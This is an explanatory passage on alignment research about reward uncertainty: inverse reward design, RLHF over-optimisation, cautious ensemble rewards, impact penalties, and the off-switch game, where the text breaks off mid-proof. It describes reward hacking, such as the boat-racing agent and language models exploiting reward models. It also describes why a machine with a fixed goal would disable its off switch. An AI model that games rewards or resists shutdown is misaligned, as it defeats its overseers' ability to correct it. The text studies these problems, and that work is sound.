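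Coherence requires that the order of the evidence not matter. Two steps west and one step east support the café equally in any order, because the odds multiply to the same number. Language models often fail this test. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, notes that their predictions can change with the order of the examples in a prompt. In the flight task, shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either kind of trained Gemma model. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant matched the assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The Bayesian-trained version also made more sensible mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%.

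To look for beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to read the Bayesian assistant's probabilities from the language model's internal activity. The probes worked from the middle layers of the network onwards, and they worked better for the model with the Bayesian teacher. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so the team also averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations that pointed strongly to one preference, such as low prices, and blended that average into the model's activity in other conversations. The recommendation should then change when the new belief calls for it and stay the same otherwise. With the two situations weighted equally, this happened 77% of the time for the model with the Bayesian teacher and 52% of the time, close to chance, for the other model. Random activity of the same strength had almost no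 effect.

They also calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs they had read from each model. For the model with the Bayesian teacher, this gave 86% agreement with the Bayesian assistant, barely more than the model's own 84%. That model was already using nearly all of its information about the user, and most of its remaining errors came from slightly wrong beliefs. For the model trained on correct answers, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its training had evidently given it information about the user that it didn't use.

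The model probably forms its beliefs partly by updating after each round, as the usual way of writing Bayes' rule would suggest, and partly by gathering the evidence from all the rounds at once. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by restricting the flow of information so that the model had to use one method or the other. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when it had to update after each round and pass the result on, and to 68% when it had to gather all the evidence at once. An exact Bayesian would reach the same posterior either way, and the researchers conclude that the model is not a genuine Bayesian decision-maker. They suggest trying other tasks with a known Bayesian solution to find out whether the same pattern appears when the hidden quantity is something other than a preference.

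## Treating a written reward as evidence: the lava experiment

A designer chooses what reward function to write, so the written function is evidence of what the designer wants, much as a step towards a café is evidence of where a pedestrian is going. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) worked out how a robot could use this evidence.

In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should drive to a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she adjusts the reward function until the robot behaves well on both. Later the robot comes across lava, which she never considered and to which her function gives an arbitrary value. A robot that maximizes the function as written may drive straight into the lava.

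The function the engineer wrote is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that scores what she actually wants. A function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in all her tests, so leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind the robot driving into lava.

### From the written reward to the intended one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. The likelihood has the same form as the choice model for pedestrians:

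P(proxy | true reward) = exp(k × V) / Z

V is the average true reward the robot would earn by following the proxy in the training situation. The rationality parameter k now describes how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z is the sum of exp(k × V) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior over true rewards.

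Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. The robot loses 1 point for each cell of dirt it crosses. For each cell of grass it loses either 3 points or 1, and it initially assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. To keep Z short, the designer has only two reward functions to choose from, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. She chooses the first, and k = 1.

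| True cost of grass per cell | True reward of the dirt route | True reward of the grass route | Chance that she chooses the dirt function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | −12 | 99.8% |
| 1 | −6 | −4 | 11.9% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that grass really costs 3 points rises from 50% to 89%.

Now suppose that a cell of lava could be worth +10, 0 or −10, with equal chances. Neither training route crosses lava, so the numbers in the table are the same whichever value is true, and the posterior still gives each value a probability of one third. *Deep Safety*, the Future of Life Institute's report on the 2017 conference where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the method, likewise describes lava-avoiding, lava-indifferent and lava-seeking rewards as equally likely in their example. The value the designer wrote for lava is irrelevant because it had no effect on the robot's behaviour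 in training.

The weights on the black corner pixels of handwritten digits also kept their prior, and the leftover uncertainty damaged the predictions. In the lava experiment, leftover uncertainty is useful because it shows which parts of the reward function the designer never tested.

### Two ways round the sum

In the example, Z has only two terms. A real designer could write any of a vast number of reward functions, and each adds a term that requires solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. The robot can't leave Z out, because Z depends on the true reward. Unlike P(D) for a neural network, it doesn't cancel when the robot compares two hypotheses. Without Z, the best explanation for any proxy would be a true reward that gives a million points to every route.

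One approximation is to draw a random sample of the functions the designer might have written, plan once for each on the training map, and add up only those terms. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to also include the hypothesis under consideration in the sum.

The other approximation sums over routes instead of reward functions, which turns the task into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave on the training map, then infers the reward as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour k times. The robot uses a larger k when it assumes a more skilled designer.

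### Caution has to be added

On a new map, the robot can reach the target by crossing six cells of dirt or by taking a shortcut across two cells of dirt and two of lava.

| Route | Lava worth +10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six cells of dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Two of dirt, two of lava | +18 | −2 | −22 | −2 | −22 |

As with the papers on the desk, a robot that maximises expected reward considers only the average reward. It therefore values lava at exactly 0, which is better than dirt, and drives into it.

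Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning. The robot samples several reward functions from the posterior and chooses the route whose worst score under any of them is highest. In the example, it takes the dirt route, because −6 is better than −22. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), relates this rule to value at risk, which measures how bad the outcome is at a low percentile. The worst of 20 samples typically lies around the lowest 5%, and the worst of a larger set tends to lie lower, so drawing more samples makes the robot more cautious.

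The planner can judge a whole route by a single worst-case reward function, or it can choose the worst case separately at each step. Choosing at each step is more pessimistic, and in preliminary tests it kept the robot out of the lava much more reliably. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because the set of reward functions is only a small sample from the posterior. One function that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot off it when the planner judges each step separately, but judging the whole route requires a single function that captures the worst case for every type of terrain.

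Worst-case planning also depends on which action counts as 0. In the desk example, the worst-case robot left the papers alone only because leaving them counted as 0. If throwing them out counts as 0 instead, leaving them is worth −10 or +20, so the robot throws them out to avoid the possible −10, even though the owner's wishes are the same.

The designers of such a robot therefore have to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three: the robot's starting position, its average experience in training, and the full range of possible routes. When the reference point is the starting position, a robot in serious doubt tends to stay where it is. Average training experience worked best, probably because most test maps still had a route much like those in training. The researchers expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

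### Lavaland

The experiments took place in Lavaland, a simulated grid where the robot moves one cell at a time. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the inferring robot with each approximation and compared it with a literal robot that maximised the proxy as written. They measured the share of runs in which each robot touched lava.

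In the two easier conditions, the robot's sensors labelled each type of terrain. The first condition had a separate label for lava and tested for side effects, which are harms the designer forgot to penalise.

The second tested for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In a boat-racing game, for example, points had seemed to go with winning until one agent circled on the spot collecting them instead of finishing the race. To imitate this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, one mistook lava for the target and the other mistook it for grass. A literal robot whose reward relied on the first sensor would head for the lava. The inferring robot considers a reward that relies on the second sensor equally likely, because both rewards produce the same behaviour in training.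 In the worst case the lava is worth no more than grass, so the robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise.

The two harder conditions had no label for lava. In each cell, the robot observed 50 noisy numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain, somewhat like raw camera data. In one condition, the designer fitted a formula to 1,000 examples so that it gave about +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the other, the designer trained a classifier to recognise these three terrains and attached the same rewards to its output. The classifier had to assign anything unfamiliar to one of the three.

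The inferring robot touched lava less often than the literal one. The paper shows the rates only as bars, but it describes the inferring robot as reliable in the easier conditions. Results were broadly similar with the fitted formula, but both robots did much worse with the classifier. The literal robot can fail if the classifier mistakes even one nearby lava cell for the target. To use invented figures, if a map has five lava cells and each has a 20% chance of being misread in this way, the chance of at least one such error is 67%. The inferring robot also does worse because the classifier discards much of the information that distinguishes lava from the other terrains.

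These results show that the method does better than taking the proxy literally, which is a weak baseline. The paper did not compare it with a simpler robot that avoids anything it has not seen in training, and such a robot might also have done well in Lavaland.

### Pots of gold and other limits

A robot that avoids everything untested will also avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would steer around just as it does lava. This caution does little harm in a small grid, but almost everything on a real street differs in some way from the training examples, and a robot that assumed the worst about every difference might never set out.

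The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be on the list of possible rewards. In Lavaland, every reward on the list is a weighted sum of features. If the only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each terrain, probably no weighted sum of them would express what the designer wants, which would be a case of misspecification.

The robot must also know which situations the designer had in mind. If it wrongly assumes that she tested it near lava, it will take the missing penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. The likelihood models her mistakes as random, but real designers may repeatedly overlook the same kind of thing. No human designers took part in the experiments. The repeated planning would also require too much computation in a complex world.

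### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea with the example of an assistant that buys flights. Alice, its designer, would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks the best flight on the training list, which is non-stop and costs $7. Because the assistant has never wrongly chosen an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one the next time.

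An agent using inverse reward design would recognise that it does not know her view of overnight flights, but it could not learn that view from the reward function she wrote. In the active method, she chooses between two reward functions, one that would lead the agent to buy an overnight flight for $6 and one that would lead it to buy a daytime flight for $8. Neither is the flight she wants, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she would pay at least $2 more to avoid travelling overnight.

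The method applies the entropy calculation from the two coins to Alice's possible answers to each question, then chooses the question whose entropy has the largest epistemic part. It therefore favours questions whose answers depend on what she wants over questions she would answer almost at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and in a small grid where the agent should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. They measured how much reward the agent lost in new environments by not knowing the true reward. Even small, randomly chosen questions did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and carefully chosen questions did better still. The method could also learn rewards in which features interact, although every question used a simple weighted sum of features.

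The designers in these tests were simulated and made errors at exactly the rate the method assumed, so real people would probably be harder to learn from. The method also can't help with lava. If a feature never appears in the training environment, all the reward functions the method could offer the designer would lead to the same behavior toward that feature, so her choice between them provides no information about it. Mindermann and colleagues suggest creating new training environments that include missing features, but a robot can't create an environment containing something that neither it nor its designer has thought of.

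Another follow-up lets designers write a reward function for each environment instead of one that works everywhere. The robot treats each function as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the likelihoods. Ellis Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan tested this with volunteers in 2018. The volunteers worked faster, found the task easier and got better robot behaviour than when they wrote a single function.

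### Fixed rewards and very capable agents

A proxy reward that works well enough for a weak robot may be dangerous for a strong one. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that, under fairly general conditions, optimising a fixed reward that omits some of the things people care about can cause unlimited losses, because the agent takes resources from whatever the reward leaves out.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed reward function would need to contain to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and an agent that can reliably find the highest-scoring outcome within its reach. An agent that acts at random is harmless here, because it takes skill to reach an extreme outcome. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be within reach, so the function must identify enough safe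 ones that the agent can achieve at least one of them. In the simplest version of their model, the required information is at least

D / a

where a is the chance that any particular outcome is attainable. D is the KL divergence between the desired chance of a safe result and the chance if the agent pursued an arbitrary goal. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the agent's choice should be safe at least half the time, D is about 4 bits and the total is 4 billion bits. This is only half a gigabyte, but collecting it from people would take at least 4 billion yes-or-no answers. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, a single outcome is a complete record of everything that happens afterwards. It might take terabytes to specify one, and the function might need to cover millions or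 billions of them.

The theorem's weakest assumption is that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that this helps little if similar outcomes are also about equally hard to reach. But a short rule such as "nobody gets hurt" sorts a huge number of very different outcomes at once. The theorem's practical importance depends on how much of what people want such rules can capture.

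The proof starts with proxies equal to the average of the posterior, which a robot would maximise if it inferred the reward and then ignored risk. The theorem covers any fixed proxy based on outcomes. A robot that scores each outcome by its worst case also maximises a fixed function, so caution alone does not avoid the problem if the assumptions hold. Marklund and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to limit the agent's capabilities, for instance by keeping its behaviour close to a harmless default, and they prove that even a proxy with very little information can then be useful. The other is to let the agent keep learning what people want and ask about outcomes it is unsure of, though they leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

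Researchers have also applied pessimism about untested features to language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers and use a reward model, trained on human judgements, to pick the best. In its formal setting, the reward model's errors all involve features outside its training data, as the errors about lava did. An important difference is that the true reward ignores those features, whereas the engineer would care very much about lava. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much true reward a developer loses by optimising a proxy, and offers a theoretical explanation of why combining several reward models helps.

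### Penalties on side effects

The research on limiting impact that Christian's chapter describes aims to make a machine cautious without inferring what the designer meant. Stuart Armstrong's brute-force proposal, covered in the interview by Wiblin and Harris, is to list millions of measurable facts about the world and penalise the agent for changing any of them without instructions. Such penalties are difficult to define well. Christian repeats a joke about an AI system that cures a patient's cancer and then kills the patient to minimise its impact, because the patient would have died without the cure.

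Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, replaces the long list with randomly chosen goals. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference. Suppose the agent has three random goals, one of which requires a certain vase to be intact. A shortcut that breaks the vase lowers the agent's best possible score on that goal from 10 to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, so the penalty is 10/3, or about 3.3. If the shortcut saves only 2 points, the agent will go round the vase. Gains in ability are penalized too, which discourages the agent from acquiring power it doesn't need.

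Random goals can work because many goals depend on the same things, such as being able to move and having objects in working order. If lava would destroy the robot, for example, the penalty will keep it out, because a destroyed robot can't achieve anything. But the penalty may miss harms that leave the agent's options unchanged, such as frightening a child. The designer also has to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty and what counts as doing nothing. In 2020 Turner and two colleagues tested the method in larger, randomly generated worlds based on the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. With just one random goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects.

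### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Much of this work comes from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016. The centre aims to steer AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people, and much of its research is on machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. Its founding researchers included Pieter Abbeel, who worked on the Stanford helicopter, and Anca Dragan, who studies how robots interact with people. Both co-wrote *Inverse Reward Design*, which the centre helped to fund. Christian is an affiliate of the centre.

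The centre's researchers have since moved on from small grids. In 2025 a team that included Russell and Dragan presented an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without itself knowing the plan. Dragan has led work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Hadfield-Menell now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. According to Tech Policy Press's profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, the group works on alignment problems in groups of AI systems, in human-robot teams, and in society's oversight of machine learning.

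## Training language models on uncertain rewards

Nobody can write a formula that scores answers to every question, so developers of language models usually train a neural network to supply the proxy reward. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

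### From comparisons to a reward

The developers start with a language model that has learned to imitate good answers. They ask people to compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single score. Training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, on the assumption that

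P(a person prefers B to A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

where r is the score. This is the choice model from the café example with k = 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 3, people should prefer B 73% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores would leave that figure unchanged, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

In the last step, the developers train the language model to maximise

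average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

The KL coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. The optimal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. If A and B are the only possible answers, start out equally likely, and the reward model scores B one point higher, the trained model gives B 73% of the time with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it gives B about 22,000 times as often as A, even if the one-point difference is a mistake by the reward model.

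### Over-optimisation

The reward model learns from answers that people have compared. As training changes the language model, it produces answers unlike these, and those that the reward model overrates become more common.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI, was an early systematic study of this effect. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

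This happened with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed the curve

d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

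Ordinary noise in the proxy score would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise by half as much as the proxy score. The proxy's errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as being larger for unusual answers.

Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

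How far a model can safely move depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, raising it from a thousand to a million increases the attainable gain by only about 40%. Their proof makes the unrealistic assumption that the rewards of different answers are independent, but the formula also closely fitted their experiments with real text.

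### A cautious effective reward

The KL penalty discourages a well-supported improvement as much as a doubtful one. If the reward model also measured its own uncertainty, training could distinguish between them.

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), at Harvard, replace the single score for an answer with a probability distribution p over scores. This could be the spread of scores from several reward models. Training still needs one number per answer, which they call the effective reward. To get a cautious one, they imagine an adversary who replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

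minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)]

To find the minimum, let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let

Q\*(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C

This is p with extra weight on the low scores. Taking logarithms gives r = −β log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Putting this into the bracket turns it into

−β log C + β × KL(Q, Q\*)

The second term is smallest, at zero, when Q equals Q\*, so the minimum is the first term:

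cautious reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

If p is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the cautious reward becomes

μ − σ²/2β

Three rules that researchers already used are special cases. When β is very large, the penalty for changing p is so high that the adversary leaves p almost unchanged, and the effective reward is the plain average. When β is close to zero, there is almost no penalty, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worst score. The third rule subtracts the variance times a number λ that the engineer chooses, which matches the bell-curve formula when λ = 1/(2β).

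Suppose ten reward models all give answer A a score of 2. Eight of them give answer B a 3, and the other two give it −1. B's average is 2.2, so B ranks higher on average reward. With β = 1, the average of e^(−r) for B is 0.8 × e^(−3) + 0.2 × e, or about 0.583, and the cautious reward is −log 0.583, or about 0.54. A's cautious reward is still 2 because all ten scores are the same, so A now ranks higher. For B, the adversary has raised the weight on the two low scores from 20% to about 93%.

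| β | Exact cautious reward of B | Bell-curve formula for B | Better answer by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.19 | 2.19 | B |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 | B |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | A |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 | A |

In the last row, the bell-curve formula gives a reward far below −1, the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it for small ensembles. With only five models, even the variance has a typical error of about 71%, and there is too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. The exact formula also depends heavily on a single low score when β is small.

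### Bayes' rule does not supply the caution

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic effective reward, from a Bayesian reading of RLHF. The starting model provides the prior over answers. The evidence is an imagined event, that the answer is "optimal", which has probability e^(r/β) if the answer's reward is r (with all scores shifted so that the highest possible is zero). When the reward is uncertain, one averages this probability over p. Bayes' rule then gives the same solution as ordinary RLHF with an effective reward of

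β log(average of e^(r/β))

This is never below the mean, and for a bell curve it equals μ + σ²/(2β). For answer B with β = 1, it is 2.78. The disagreement among the reward models now counts in B's favour because the exponential gives the eight high scores far more influence than the two low ones.

A system that maximises expected reward would use B's average of 2.2, as the robot with the papers did. The same beliefs about B can therefore give a reward of 0.54, 2.2 or 2.78, depending on how the system uses them. To be cautious, the system needs a principle beyond those beliefs. Here that principle is the adversary, and for the robot in Lavaland it was risk-averse planning.

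The strength of the caution is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary's penalty and for the penalty on moving away from the starting model, but only for simplicity, and they say the two can differ. If they are equal, an engineer who lowers β to let the language model learn more from the reward also makes training more pessimistic about every disagreement. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show that this is a good setting.

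### Ensembles of reward models

The three older rules come from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which Coste, Anwar and colleagues at Cambridge and University College London tested them. They adopted the gold-model design and trained ensembles of five small reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some tests they also reversed a quarter of the labels, because human judges disagree roughly that often.

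In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores prevented over-optimisation in both cases. Averaging alone did not prevent it with noisy labels, because one reward model that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the average.

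In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 and ended with a much lower gold score.

In the best-of-n tests, Coste and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.5. The Harvard formula gives that value for β = 1, but it gives λ = 50 for β = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for variances that do not match the real uncertainty. An engineer who takes λ from the formula cannot adjust it in this way, and so depends on the variances being right.

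Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), at Google, reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. For each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models built from different language models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

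The researchers made ensembles of five reward models and had a larger reward model compare the chosen summaries with summaries from the starting model. Summaries chosen by averaging over reward models from five separate original models won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from one original model and 85.3% for a typical single reward model. More cautious rules for combining scores added little. Averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the worst score generally did worse than the other rules. Much of the benefit seems to have come from combining varied models.

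Comparisons between answers determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. One reward model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another does, and the variance between their scores would then be large even though both give the same result for every comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this before combining the scores by adding a training term that keeps them centred near zero.

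No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. After the researchers trained the language model for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, which made errors easy to avoid.

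The cautious formula cannot prevent this. If all ten reward models in the earlier example gave an extra 2 points for a list, the variance would stay the same and the cautious reward would rise by the full 2 points. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members disagree mostly about borderline cases, and may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that as an ensemble grows, the independent errors cancel, but training still converges on whatever bias the members share. The study of language-model ensembles found the same hidden error.

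### Penalising unfamiliar answers

One response is to measure how unfamiliar an answer is without relying on disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* freezes the early layers of a reward model and trains a small network to predict their output on typical answers. The network's prediction error is low for typical answers and tends to be high for strange ones. The method subtracts this error, multiplied by a weight, from the reward.

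They tested the method on a language model with 3 billion weights, which generated up to 512 answers per question. They trained the small network only on answers to school mathematics problems, without labels showing which were right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

| How the system picks an answer | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Mixed reasoning |
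|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Choosing answers with the reward model alone eventually gave worse results as the number of candidates grew, and the answers chosen for the reasoning puzzles were almost always wrong. The penalty prevented most of this decline. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about loads of laundry near the top of 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

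On the two unfamiliar sets of problems, the best results came from ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. This suggests that the reward model was misleading there. A typical answer is often correct when the language model is reasonably competent and follows the required format, but the method is limited because the penalty would favour the usual mistake on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

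The small network also works worse if it predicts the reward model's layers too accurately. Larger versions made better predictions but were worse at picking answers, because they also predicted the layers well on strange answers.

Caution early in training may do harm later. Developers often train a model first on a fixed set of comparisons and then on its own new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept closer to their starting point in the first stage exploited the reward model more in the second.

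### Bayesian reward models

A prior can address some shared errors directly. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. An ordinary reward model's last layer adds up many features of an answer, with positive and negative weights. Theirs describes each answer by a list of factors and computes

reward = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

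where θ is how strongly a factor is present in this answer and Φ is how much the factor counts in general. Neither can be negative, and the prior pulls most of them towards zero. A feature such as length, which only happens to go with good answers, should then lose its influence. Variational inference fits a distribution to each quantity. The spread in θ represents noise in people's judgements, which is aleatoric, and the spread in Φ represents epistemic uncertainty about what matters.

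With 40,000 comparisons and a language model of 2 billion weights, the method predicted 74.2% of new human choices from the same collection, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the figures were 83.6%, 70.3% and 72.2%. On a test in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

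The evidence from full RLHF training is weaker. Duan and colleagues tested two language models on eight benchmarks. By the individual scores they list, average accuracy rose by about 7.5 points for one model and 0.2 for the other, and two benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7.5-point gain. They report gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points because they give the models' averages before training as 62.8 and 55.7, while the listed scores average 67.5 and 62.1. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%, with the rest tied. This comparison is small and does not separate the effect of the new reward model from that of RLHF in general.

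The method is also less Bayesian than it looks. The researchers weight the KL terms that represent the prior by 0.00001, instead of by 1 as in the standard variational formula. This makes the posterior extremely cold, so its spread may greatly understate the real uncertainty.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared several ways of measuring a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying model, and whether it had already been trained as a reward model, mattered more than the choice of method. The study did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after RLHF. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) proposes avoiding the extra computation of an ensemble by using a single reward model that gives each answer a calibrated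 range of scores. Training then takes the width of that range into account.

### What leading laboratories do

OpenAI and Google researchers produced some of the main evidence on over-optimisation, but it is not publicly known whether any leading laboratory trains its released models on cautious rewards. In the closest public work, from Google DeepMind, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses reward uncertainty for a different purpose, which is to choose the answers people compare so that each comparison provides as much information as possible. The reward model and the language model both keep learning as comparisons come in.

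With Google's Gemma models, the method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset of 200,000. The researchers expect a million comparisons to match a billion with ordinary RLHF, but this extrapolates far beyond their tests. The method also makes other changes, such as a small positive adjustment to every reward signal, so uncertainty may account for only part of the gain.

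In this method, uncertainty about an answer is a reason to ask people about it. With cautious rewards, the language model only learns to avoid the answer, and the uncertainty remains unless someone collects new comparisons. Assistance games are an alternative that lets the machine keep learning what a person wants while it works.

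## The off-switch game: when doubt makes a machine defer

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, which only the person knows at the start. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the simplest version, with a single decision, to study deference, in which a machine leaves a choice to a person, including whether to switch the machine off.

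Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors tried to solve the problem by adjusting the machine's reward. At best, this produced a robot that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

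### Why a robot in doubt prefers to wait

A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling the off switch and going ahead. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
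- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

If the person is rational, the robot does best to wait. The proof takes four steps:

1. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.
2. Waiting therefore has the same result as acting at once when the action is good, and avoids the loss when it is bad. Its advantage over acting is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss if it is.
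3. Waiting has the same result as switching off when the action is bad, and captures the gain when it is good. Its advantage over switching off is the probability that the action is good times the average gain if it is.
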